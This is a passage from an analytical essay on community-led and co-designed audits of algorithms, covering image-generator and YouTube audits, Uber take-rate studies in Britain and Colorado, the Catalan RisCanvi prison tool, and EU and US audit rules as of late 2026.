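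Rezk and colleagues used the discussions to build a taxonomy of harms specific to search. It covers familiar concerns such as misinformation, stereotypes and political polarisation, along with practical ones such as having no way to report a bad result or find out where an article came from. It also includes vulnerability to manipulation, which participants mostly raised after the facilitators revealed the planted result. The taxonomy therefore combines harms that participants identified on their own and one that they learned about in the workshop.

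### Tools for writing usable reports

Ordinary users may notice a harm but describe it too vaguely for a developer to act on. IndieLabel, the 2022 tool behind the user audit of Perspective API, mainly helped users audit at scale by extending a few of a person's ratings to a large collection of comments. WeAudit focuses more on helping users explain the harms they find. They can compare the pictures an image generator makes for two prompts, look at worked examples from expert audits, and see which topics other people have covered. In the report form, they describe what they observed, why it might be harmful and to whom, and what a corrected picture would look like.

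In a study by Deng and colleagues, 45 university students spent 40 minutes examining Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The students submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared two prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those for "Indian people", which were of much higher quality. Ten people who evaluate generative AI in industry then reviewed the reports and found them detailed enough to be useful.

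Students submitted many reports, but the reports covered a fairly narrow range. Of the 205 labels students used to identify affected groups, 37% were for race and 32% for gender. Students who viewed more worked examples submitted more reports for each prompt they tried, with a correlation of 0.77, but many of their reports were variations on those examples, which showed harms that experts had already found. One student reported on "professional" and "unprofessional" headshots immediately after viewing an example about professional and unprofessional hairstyles.

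Deng and colleagues say that the students found previously undetected harms, but their evidence shows that the students noticed things they themselves had missed at first. To show that the harms were new to experts, the researchers would have needed to compare the students' reports with earlier audits or have experts examine the same software.

To check the reports, Deng and colleagues paid 84 other people to read them. On average, about 80% of readers said they could understand why the writer considered the picture harmful. When readers disagreed, the reason was usually unclear writing. But in a few cases, most readers didn't understand a harm that everyone on the research team did. The researchers suspect that the writers of these reports belonged to groups with few members among the readers. If so, majority votes could discard harms that only affected people recognise.

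### Lived experience combined with technical training

*Queering the Audits* asked participants to draw on their own lives. Sixteen queer people at an AI conference split into four groups, and each group had 30 minutes to analyse a hypothetical system. One group examined a therapy chatbot for queer young people, and another examined a free chatbot that sells advertising based on what users confide in it. A third examined software that removes sexually explicit images, and the fourth examined the work of labelling hateful posts to train moderation software.

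Participants pointed out that someone who mentions a gambling problem might see casino advertisements, and that labelling homophobic posts all day would be especially distressing for a queer worker. They added that a chatbot that always agrees with its users might make young people less likely to see a therapist who would challenge them, but that it might also be the safest option available to a young person with a hostile family.

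Researchers had already described many of these harms, and the organisers say the findings fit patterns in the existing literature. This makes the harms more credible but weakens the case that experts had missed them. All 16 participants also had backgrounds in AI, and the organisers assigned them to systems that matched their expertise. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of their knowledge of these harms came from being queer and how much from working in the field.

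All four groups traced harms to the way developers had defined the problem and collected the data. But the worksheet had asked who decided that the problem needed solving and whose data the system included. The organisers accept that these questions may have produced the agreement. They also say they can't show an advantage over technical audits, because nobody carried out a technical audit of the same systems.

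### Testing Kyrgyz parents' suspicions about YouTube

In Kyrgyzstan, researchers tested a suspicion that came from affected people. *Empire Amplifier* grew out of about eight months of fieldwork with 15 Kyrgyz families, with 46 children, in the capital, Bishkek. The researchers had gone there to study language change, and parents and teachers told them that YouTube was drawing children away from Kyrgyz and towards Russian, the language of the country's former rulers. Of 74 videos the researchers saw children watch, 70 were in Russian. After one family blocked popular Russian bloggers, its children watched almost entirely in English.

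The parents could see what their children watched, but they couldn't tell whether YouTube was promoting videos in Russian or the children were choosing them. To find out, the researchers wrote programs that posed as users in Kyrgyzstan and recorded what YouTube recommended. The programs collected 10,741 different videos. Two students from a university in Bishkek labelled the languages in each video, and a third decided when they disagreed.

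The first experiment opened YouTube's homepage as a new user, 232 times in Bishkek and 232 times in Kochkor, a village in a region where only 0.06% of people are native Russian speakers. Russian and Kyrgyz videos appeared about equally often in Bishkek. Russian videos appeared slightly more often in Kochkor, but the difference could be due to chance. YouTube evidently adjusted little or not at all for the villagers' language.

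The second experiment ran 144 popular search terms, 59 of them associated with children, in their original form and in Russian and Kyrgyz translations. The odds of getting a Russian video were about 1.5 times as high for the children's terms as for the adults'. For example, if an adult's search had a 40% chance of returning a Russian video, a child's would have a 50% chance. For words spelled the same in both languages, such as "Minecraft", the odds of a Russian result were nearly five times those of a Kyrgyz one.

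In the third experiment, each program played ten videos to establish an interest and then browsed for eight steps. After ten Kyrgyz videos for adults, YouTube continued to recommend mostly Kyrgyz videos. After ten Kyrgyz videos for children, it began with Kyrgyz videos, but by the eighth step both English videos and videos without any words outnumbered Kyrgyz ones in its recommendations. A shortage of Kyrgyz children's videos is unlikely to be the reason, because two channels alone offered more than 1,300 hours of them.

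The audit therefore supported the parents' main suspicion but changed some details. Children searching for their favourite subjects would see a lot of Russian, as the parents feared, while a child who had been watching Kyrgyz cartoons would drift mostly towards English or wordless videos. The researchers also tested a remedy in which a program played ten Kyrgyz videos for adults before the children's videos, as if a parent had handed over a phone. Kyrgyz then stayed ahead of Russian and English at all eight steps.

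The experiments measured recommendations, so they can't show that YouTube changed the language children speak. They also don't show that experts would have missed the problem, though many probably would have. Most audits of online platforms have taken place in the United States or Western Europe, and the researchers know of no earlier audit that examined how algorithms spread Indigenous content.

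The researchers also tried to repeat the audit in Haiti, Algeria and Ukraine. In Algeria they expected YouTube to favour French, the former colonial language, but it most often recommended recitations from the Quran. They couldn't interpret this result without knowing what worried people there. They used much the same method as in the original audit but learned less when they had no local account of the problem. However, YouTube may simply not promote a colonial language in Algeria, so this accidental comparison isn't a fair test of community knowledge.

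### A trial of lay and expert auditors

Affected people do name harms that taxonomies and standard scores leave out, but none of these studies tested whether they find more real harm per hour than experts do. The closest available figure comes from WeAudit, in which 45 students working for 40 minutes each wrote 164 reports, or about five and a half per person-hour. But many reports overlapped, and Deng and colleagues didn't count the distinct harms or ask experts to work for the same time.

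It is also hard to tell what made the participants' contributions different, because each study combined personal experience and technical knowledge in its own way:

| Study | Participants | Personal stake in the systems | Knowledge of AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues | 110 online workers | Mostly unknown | Passed a short test on bias | Researchers' own scores and lists |
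| Di Campli San Vito and colleagues | 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents | Possible users or affected people | No expertise | Published taxonomies |
| Rezk and colleagues | 21 people recruited at a university | Users of search engines | Mixed | Relevance scores and a planted fault |
| Deng and colleagues | 45 students | Varied by report | Mixed | None with experts |
| *Queering the Audits* | 16 queer conference attendees | Close to their own lives | Backgrounds in AI | None |
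| *Empire Amplifier* | 15 Kyrgyz families | Directly affected | Not a requirement | The researchers' own experiments |

A trial could separate the effect of having claimed benefits from the effect of technical training by recruiting four groups to examine a copy of the benefits office's fraud model: claimants with and without training, and people who have never claimed, with and without training. They would work in pairs for the same number of hours with the same anonymised files. The organisers could also pair untrained claimants with professional auditors, since that is closest to a co-designed audit.

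The organisers would plant some faults, as in the search workshops, so that they knew what there was to find. One might be an error in the code, and another might be a letter that gives people without a fixed address no practical way to reply. Claimants and auditors should each design half of the faults, because a list written only by auditors would favour auditors.

Participants would also report harms that nobody had planted. An editor could first rewrite these reports in a uniform style to hide who wrote them. A panel of claimants and specialists would then check each one against the files or with the people concerned. WeAudit's experience is a reason not to reject a report by simple majority. If claimants on the panel recognise a harm and specialists don't, the organisers should investigate it further.

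The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose pairs of auditors confirm ten harms on average, with a standard deviation of four, and pairs of claimants confirm 13. The organisers would need nearly 30 pairs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They should also compare the severity of the harms, because ten minor faults may matter less than one that leaves people without rent money. They should compare the cost of finding the harms too, because auditors usually charge more than claimants receive.

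The overlap between the lists would be as informative as their length. If the claimants confirmed 20 harms, the auditors confirmed 30, and six were on both lists, the auditors would have found 30% of what the claimants found. If the two groups had searched independently, this would suggest about 100 harms in total (30 ÷ 0.3), of which they had found 44. The true total would probably be lower, because harms that are obvious to claimants may be hard for auditors to see, which shrinks the overlap and inflates the estimate. A small overlap would still mean that the office needed both groups. If the auditors found almost everything the claimants did and many more harms, claimants would add little to the search, and the case for involving them would have to rest on their right to help decide.

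## Whether co-designed audits change anything

Even if claimants and auditors gave the benefits office a complete list of harms, the office could leave its fraud model unchanged. To find out whether co-designed audits change anything, researchers have to follow them from the first question to the system owner's response, and few projects have published enough detail for that. Two of the better documented projects, in Britain and Colorado, concern the pay of ride-hailing drivers.

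### Two years with Uber drivers

In Britain, Uber used to calculate fares from distance and time and keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, and by that summer the system covered the whole country. Software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, based on place, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Uber also removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly earnings reports and banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid.

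*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* describes a two-year project in which Reuben Binns, Jake Stein and colleagues at the University of Oxford examined the effects with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain data about their work. Two of the researchers regularly spent days at its offices and also went to union meetings and protests. Drivers authorised the organisation to make subject access requests for them, and 258 contributed records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber usually sent 40 to 45 files for each driver, in formats that the organisation's staff found hard to use. The researchers built a tool that cleaned the files on a laptop in the organisation's office, and they received copies without names or contact details.

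The researchers then drew simple charts and discussed them with organisers and, in one session, with 15 drivers. That session helped settle what the audit would measure. Drivers had noticed longer waits between jobs, which they blamed on Uber recruiting too many new drivers. Some suspected that the app sent less work to anyone who turned jobs down, so the researchers compared drivers' pay with the share of jobs they accepted. One driver had earned £32 for a trip and learned that the passenger paid £64, and several doubted Uber's claim that it kept only 25%.

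That share is the take rate. If a passenger pays £20 and the driver receives £12, Uber keeps £8, a take rate of 40%.

Hourly pay is harder to define because Uber and its drivers disagree about which hours count. Suppose a driver logs in for five hours, spends three of them driving to passengers or carrying them, and earns £60. Uber counts only the three hours, which makes £20 an hour. A British employment tribunal counted all the time a driver was logged in and ready to work, and the Supreme Court upheld its view in 2021. The driver earned £12 an hour by that definition. The researchers plotted both rates, and drivers called the tribunal's version "the real line".

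Neither measure is a fairness metric. The researchers deliberately avoided the standard ones because they wanted measures that fitted the drivers' concerns, and they cited a warning that audits rely too heavily on a few popular metrics. A fairness metric compares groups of drivers, but these drivers were complaining about how Uber divided the money between itself and all of them. If Uber cut everyone's pay by a fifth, the ratio between any two groups' pay would stay the same. Without a fairness metric, however, the audit can't show whether Uber pays some groups, such as women or older drivers, less than others.

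### Lower pay and an unchanged average

The table compares the periods before and after dynamic pricing. The two pay figures cover the year before and the year after the change. They are adjusted for inflation, but costs such as fuel and insurance have not been deducted. The last row covers January 2020 to February 2022 and March 2023 to October 2024.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour logged in | £22.20 | £19.06 |
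| Pay per hour driving to or carrying passengers | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean take rate | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median take rate | 25% | 29% |
| Amount left for Uber per hour of driving, after the driver's pay | £8.47 | £11.70 |

Pay fell by 14% on the tribunal's definition of work but only 3% on Uber's, which excludes time spent waiting for a job. Dividing the first row by the second gives a rough estimate of the share of logged-in time that drivers spent on jobs, which fell from 60% to 53%. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for the next job than carrying passengers. An audit using Uber's definition would have missed most of the loss in pay.

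The mean take rate supports Uber's statement that its average share hadn't changed. But Uber took larger shares of expensive fares, so it could keep more money without raising that average. Suppose two passengers pay £10 and £30. At a flat 25%, Uber keeps £10 of the £40. If it instead takes 10% of the cheap fare and 40% of the expensive one, the average take rate is still 25%, but Uber keeps £13. On some real trips it took more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

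The 38% rise in the last row of the table may overstate the change. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers adjusted the two amounts for inflation, which was high at the time. Their interpretation also assumes that Uber's other costs per trip stayed about the same.

Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change. The researchers found no clear difference between them in hours worked or years of experience, though the drivers whose hourly earnings rose tended to accept more of the jobs they were offered.

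The evidence that pay became less predictable is weaker. Drivers said they could no longer guess what a trip would pay, so the researchers trained models to predict pay from more than 60 details of each trip, including its distance and time of day. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 is no better than using the average, and a negative score is worse. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, while one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. However, a model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023 and 0.83 on 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that drivers' old knowledge had lost its value. Uber had also changed the meaning of one fare field in its records in 2022 and apparently changed it back a year later, which could have distorted the predictions of a model that used it. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, so drivers may at least be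 able to learn the new pattern.

The 258 drivers were volunteers from a workforce of about 100,000, and people with complaints may have been more likely to join. The audit also can't separate the effects of dynamic pricing from those of other changes in the same period. The drivers attributed their longer waits to Uber recruiting too many people, which would lengthen waits under any pricing system.

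### How the drivers' campaign used the findings

In December 2024 Uber began to show drivers a weekly average of its take rate. It is hard to attribute this change to the audit, because the audit came out six months later and drivers had been protesting about hidden fares for some time. A weekly average also doesn't show which trips Uber takes most from, which is the pattern the audit found. Uber subtracts passenger discounts and some fees before calculating the figure, so it is lower than the researchers' figure would be.

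Worker Info Exchange used the results in its campaigns, including a call for British city governments to collect and publish better data on ride-hailing. Some drivers also said that charts of their pay could help them decide whether to keep working for Uber. The audit gave drivers evidence they couldn't have assembled alone, but the paper documents no resulting improvement in pay or change to the algorithm.

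Nobody ran an expert-only audit of the same records for comparison. A statistician with the files could have calculated every figure in the table. Getting the files was the hard part, because drivers had to trust somebody with years of detailed records of their movements, and most researchers don't have the staff or lawyers to pursue hundreds of access requests.

### FairFare and the Colorado transparency law

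After a bill on transparency in ride-hailing failed in Colorado in 2023, a drivers' union there planned to try again in 2024. Some of its organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists because the lobbyists could cite internal figures, so the union wanted its own. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) describe the tool they built with the union to collect them.

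The researchers had a grant for community-led audits but no fixed question. Union members first wanted to investigate misleading bonus offers. These offers disappear after 15 to 30 seconds, so drivers would have had to take screenshots while driving. An organiser then suggested investigating the take rate, after hearing from members who had received far less than their passengers paid.

Drivers also prevented a mistake in the method. The researchers had planned to put a notice in each car asking passengers to scan a code and enter what they had paid. Drivers warned that if a passenger complained, Uber might bar the driver from the app. The team switched to Argyle, a commercial service that retrieves a driver's records from Uber with the driver's permission. The researchers may have missed the problem because the original plan didn't put their own income at risk.

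Over 18 months the union recruited 45 drivers, whose records covered 76,625 trips going back to 2017. Passengers paid $24.71 on average and Uber kept $7.44, or 30%. The team discarded trips on which Uber lost money, which the British researchers had kept, so Uber's true average share was somewhat lower. In a survey, drivers guessed that Uber kept 55% of their fares and said 21% would be fair. Uber actually kept 33% of those drivers' fares.

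The data therefore supported the complaint that Uber took more than drivers thought fair, but contradicted their belief about how much more. This was awkward for the campaign, because organisers got more use from extreme cases, such as trips on which Uber kept 80% or more. Calacci and colleagues report that they looked for other data when the averages didn't match members' stories. A union is entitled to choose its best examples, but an audit meant to persuade outsiders has to publish the averages as well, which is why it matters to agree on publication in advance.

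Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 24-75 on 5 June 2024. According to Calacci and colleagues, the law required companies from February 2025 to show on a single screen, after each trip, what the passenger had paid and what the driver received before tips. Those two figures are enough to work out the take rate. The law also gives drivers more information about each offer, more time to consider it and a formal process when a company bars them. It sets no minimum pay and no limit on the take rate.

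The evidence that FairFare influenced the law comes from one 45-minute interview with two union officers. They said the data had given them a clearer idea of what to argue for and helped them demand transparency. Calacci and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is weak, because one of the researchers worked part-time for the union and the officers, who hoped to keep working with the team, had little reason to criticise the tool. The researchers also say they can't trace any phrase in the law to their data, although in their conclusion they claim a direct influence on the law's language. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* repeats that the project influenced the law, but it cites the same paper, so it adds no independent support.

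Comparing the two bills would be a good first step toward a better test. If the 2023 bill already required companies to show both amounts, FairFare can't have inspired that clause, though it may have helped the clause survive. Interviews with legislators and the companies' lobbyists could show whether the figures changed anyone's position. The companies took part in negotiating the final text, so their influence may also help explain why it doesn't limit take rates.

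The study's data ends in November 2024, before companies had to start disclosing fares, so it has no evidence on enforcement or on drivers' later pay. The law's effect will also be difficult to measure because take rates were already changing. Among the union's drivers, the rate fell from a peak of about 44% around 2021 and 2022 to about 24% in 2024 before starting to rise again, so a low rate in 2025 wouldn't prove that the law had worked. Organisers suggested comparing states with and without such laws. That may be feasible, since by late 2024 more than 500 drivers across the country had given FairFare records of over 800,000 trips.

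### Eticas and the Catalan prison algorithm

Eticas, an organisation in Spain that audits algorithms, promotes a method it calls the community-led audit. Auditors listen to a community to find a system worth examining, plan the audit with its members and design the results so that the community can use them in campaigns or in court. In *Community-led AI Audits*, Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum offer three cases in support of the method. All three writers belong to Eticas, so they have an interest in the method's success. They acknowledge that participation varied, and they don't show that affected people or their organisations had the final say in any of the cases.

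The most detailed case concerns RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, harm themselves or be violent in prison. The full version scores 43 factors, including education and history of violence. Judges considering parole receive a report that includes the result.

Eticas itself seems to have chosen to audit RisCanvi. Its founder, Gemma Galdon-Clavell, was already criticising the system in El Periódico (2021), saying it could keep disadvantaged people in prison by overestimating the danger they posed. Women in AI's *Announcing the Results of the First DIVERSIFAIR Audit* (2024) presents the audit as the first in a wider project in which Eticas was a partner. Irídia, which defends prisoners' rights, identified the people to interview, built trust with them and helped with the interviews. Prisoners could hardly have proposed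 the subject, since Eticas found that they were the people least aware that RisCanvi existed. Any method that begins by asking people which systems worry them will have this problem with systems they don't know about.

The audit combined the interviews with public data. Prison workers said they didn't know how RisCanvi calculated risk and didn't feel able to contradict it. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* adds that staff changed the result in fewer than 5% of cases, though they may have left some results unchanged because they agreed with them. Eticas also compared risk factors and outcomes for about 3,600 people released in 2015 and concluded that RisCanvi was unreliable. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who helped design the tool, replied that it had changed substantially since 2015 and now distinguished between kinds of violence, which he believed had reduced errors (Desmarais, 2024, *Algorithm used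 in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*). Eticas couldn't easily answer this without newer data.

The Catalan justice department had meanwhile commissioned its own audit from a data company, Dribia Data Research, which received the internal records. The resulting *Informe Tiresias* (2024) measured how often RisCanvi gave a higher risk score to a random person who went on to have an incident than to a random person who didn't. Random guessing would give 50%. RisCanvi's results ranged from 57% to 85% depending on the type of risk and the version, and the full version reached 65% for reoffending in general. The audit found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version. But at the current cut-offs, that version failed to give a high-risk rating to 81% of the people who reoffended, and it gave one to 6% of those who didn't.

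The two audits found different things partly because they used different evidence. Dribia Data Research examined the algorithm's results but not what staff do with them, while Eticas learned about the staff but had only old outcome data. A single audit with both the records and the interviews would have been stronger than either.

The department seems to have used only one of the two audits in its public account of RisCanvi. It didn't answer Desmarais before her article appeared. In Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025), the department quotes a verdict of "robust predictive capacity" from the audit it commissioned and says it plans to recalibrate the algorithm that year. The article doesn't mention Eticas. The commissioned audit had advised replacing the model or, failing that, reviewing its cut-offs, so it could plausibly have influenced the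 plan.

The department faced other pressures too. Andrés Pueyo and a colleague had found that many prisoners with low-risk ratings committed violent acts, and in 2024 a prisoner had murdered a cook in a Catalan jail. A department worried about missed violence might lower its cut-offs, which would give more prisoners high-risk ratings. That change to the algorithm would be the opposite of what Galdon-Clavell had wanted.

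RisCanvi was still in use in July 2026, according to *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026). Martínez Cristóbal criticizes the system but takes his performance figures from the government-funded audit. Access to the records apparently made that audit useful to both sides.

### An insurance tool, Roma neighbourhoods and a claim about lives saved

Eticas's second case is Azul, a Zurich Insurance Group tool in Spain. Azul scans a customer's face through a webcam, estimates the person's age and body mass index and whether they smoke, and suggests a price for life insurance. Eticas tested how it treated people with Down syndrome, whose faces it might misread. Participants donated their data and were recruited by Cedown Jerez, an organisation that supports people with the condition. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues say the organisation had trust and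 contacts that auditors would have needed years to build. They don't say whether its members asked for the audit, how much the prices differed or how Zurich responded.

The third audit examines whether ride-hailing apps charge more or provide worse service in Roma neighbourhoods. No official records show where many of these settlements are, partly because residents have reason to distrust the authorities. Fundación Secretariado Gitano, which has worked with Roma communities for years, gave Eticas its own map of them. The audit was unfinished in January 2025, so the companies had no findings to respond to yet. It is unclear from the account who chose the question. The map could endanger residents if someone hostile obtained it, so control over the data matters at least as much here as control over the findings.

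Eticas's boldest claim of impact concerns a fourth system, VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess how dangerous a violent partner is. On Eticas Foundation's web page *Community-led AI Audits*, the Ana Bella Foundation, which works with women who have survived such violence, says that its joint audit with Eticas contributed to a new version of the system and was instrumental in saving lives. The Ana Bella Foundation knows the subject well and its view deserves attention, but the page is also an appeal for donations and partners, and it has no details of which recommendation the police adopted or how anyone counted the lives saved. A dated list of changes and a police statement of the reasons for them would be much better evidence.

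### What gives an owner a reason to act

In these cases, owners had more reason to respond to courts, legislators and violent incidents than to an auditor's report. An audit can still matter by giving evidence to someone with power over the owner.

Litigation produced the clearest change at Uber. The company had resisted change for years and treated British drivers as independent contractors until the 2021 ruling. It then accepted some of an employer's duties, but it still doesn't pay for waiting time. The audit's figures for pay per logged-in hour could be useful in a further case because they use the tribunal's definition of working time. Claimants whose benefits the office has wrongly stopped could use an audit in the same way if the investigators kept records good enough for a court.

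A right to data helps people build a case but doesn't oblige a company to change anything. Worker Info Exchange often had to complain to regulators or use lawyers before companies answered its requests for data, and Calacci and colleagues say non-compliance hampered its work. Companies also decide how to store the data. When Uber changed the fare field in 2022, the researchers lost a year of take rates, the share of each fare that Uber keeps.

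Bargaining power depends on what the owner would lose. One British driver said that drivers had accepted dynamic pricing because they had no other option. Uber would lose little if the 258 volunteers left, since other drivers were already waiting for work. It would lose more from a strike by thousands, and an audit could help drivers organise one by showing them that they share a problem. Benefit claimants can't strike, so they depend more on courts, elections and the press.

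Publicity works best when a system's owner can fix the problem cheaply. Microsoft and IBM released better versions of their face software within months of Gender Shades, and the more accurate software was also a better product. Taking a smaller share of fares would cost Uber money on every trip. When reporters asked about trips on which drivers received little more than half the fare, a spokesman said that Uber's share was lower when averaged over the week. The audit makes that answer less persuasive, but passengers who want a cheap ride may not care much about how Uber divides the fare.

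Requiring a system's owner to reply in public, as officials must at India's social audits, at least creates a record that courts and journalists can use. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues advise auditors and communities to decide on legal or political action before setting an audit's scope. The Colorado project followed roughly that order, since the union had a bill in mind before the researchers wrote any software. Planning the action first makes an audit more likely to lead to change, but it also gives the owner a reason to call the audit campaign material.

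### Access and audit rules in late 2026

Data protection law in the European Union and Britain provides for the subject access requests that made the Uber audit possible. It also lets people contest significant decisions that software made alone and give their views, but only about their own cases. An organisation planning high-risk use of personal data must seek the views of the people concerned only "where appropriate", which gives it wide discretion to decide that consultation isn't needed. A benefits office that considered its fraud model too sensitive to discuss might rely on this.

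The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. Unlike Worker Info Exchange's findings, the audit reports go to the European Commission, which can take enforcement action. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and watching a procedure once, and they differed widely in how they tested the same duty.

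The standard they followed allows them to question people outside the company, but in practice this step usually means interviewing managers. Relying on a company's own explanations is risky. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts by saying the user had commented on similar ones, although those accounts had never commented on anything. The researchers propose that auditors use test accounts, which would catch this sort of error but wouldn't show which harms users care about.

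The EU's AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, requires that people can oversee high-risk systems and overrule them. An official holds that power, and a prisoner with a RisCanvi score has no part in it. Martínez Cristóbal argues that the duty fails in practice because an official who overrules the software takes the blame if the prisoner reoffends, while one who follows it can blame the protocol. He draws on legal texts, earlier studies and audit reports to explain why officials might defer to the software, but he does not measure how often they do.

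The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closest to requiring what advocates of co-design want. Companies like Uber must consult workers' representatives before they introduce or substantially change automated systems that manage or monitor people. The representatives also take part in an evaluation of the systems' effects at least every two years, and they can call on an expert, with larger companies paying the expense. National governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into their own laws, so its practical effect in late 2026 depended on the country. The directive gives workers a right to be consulted but no veto, and it doesn't apply in Britain, where the drivers in the Oxford audit work.

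In the United States, the rules closest to these cases are state and local. Besides Colorado's law, New York City and Chicago require ride-hailing companies to release trip data, and Washington State requires them to give drivers information about each ride. These rules make an audit easier but don't give drivers a say in the algorithm. Calacci and colleagues point out that the city data leaves out drivers' demographics and can't be linked to individual drivers' accounts of their work. Seattle's surveillance law gives the public a hearing, but only on technology the city itself uses.

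The right to be heard as a group is strongest for platform workers in the EU, who have recognised representatives and an employer to negotiate with. A driver in Paris may get a paid expert to examine Uber's next pricing system. A benefit claimant in the same city has a right to a copy of her file and can challenge the decision about her payments, but the Platform Work Directive gives her no say over the model that flagged her.
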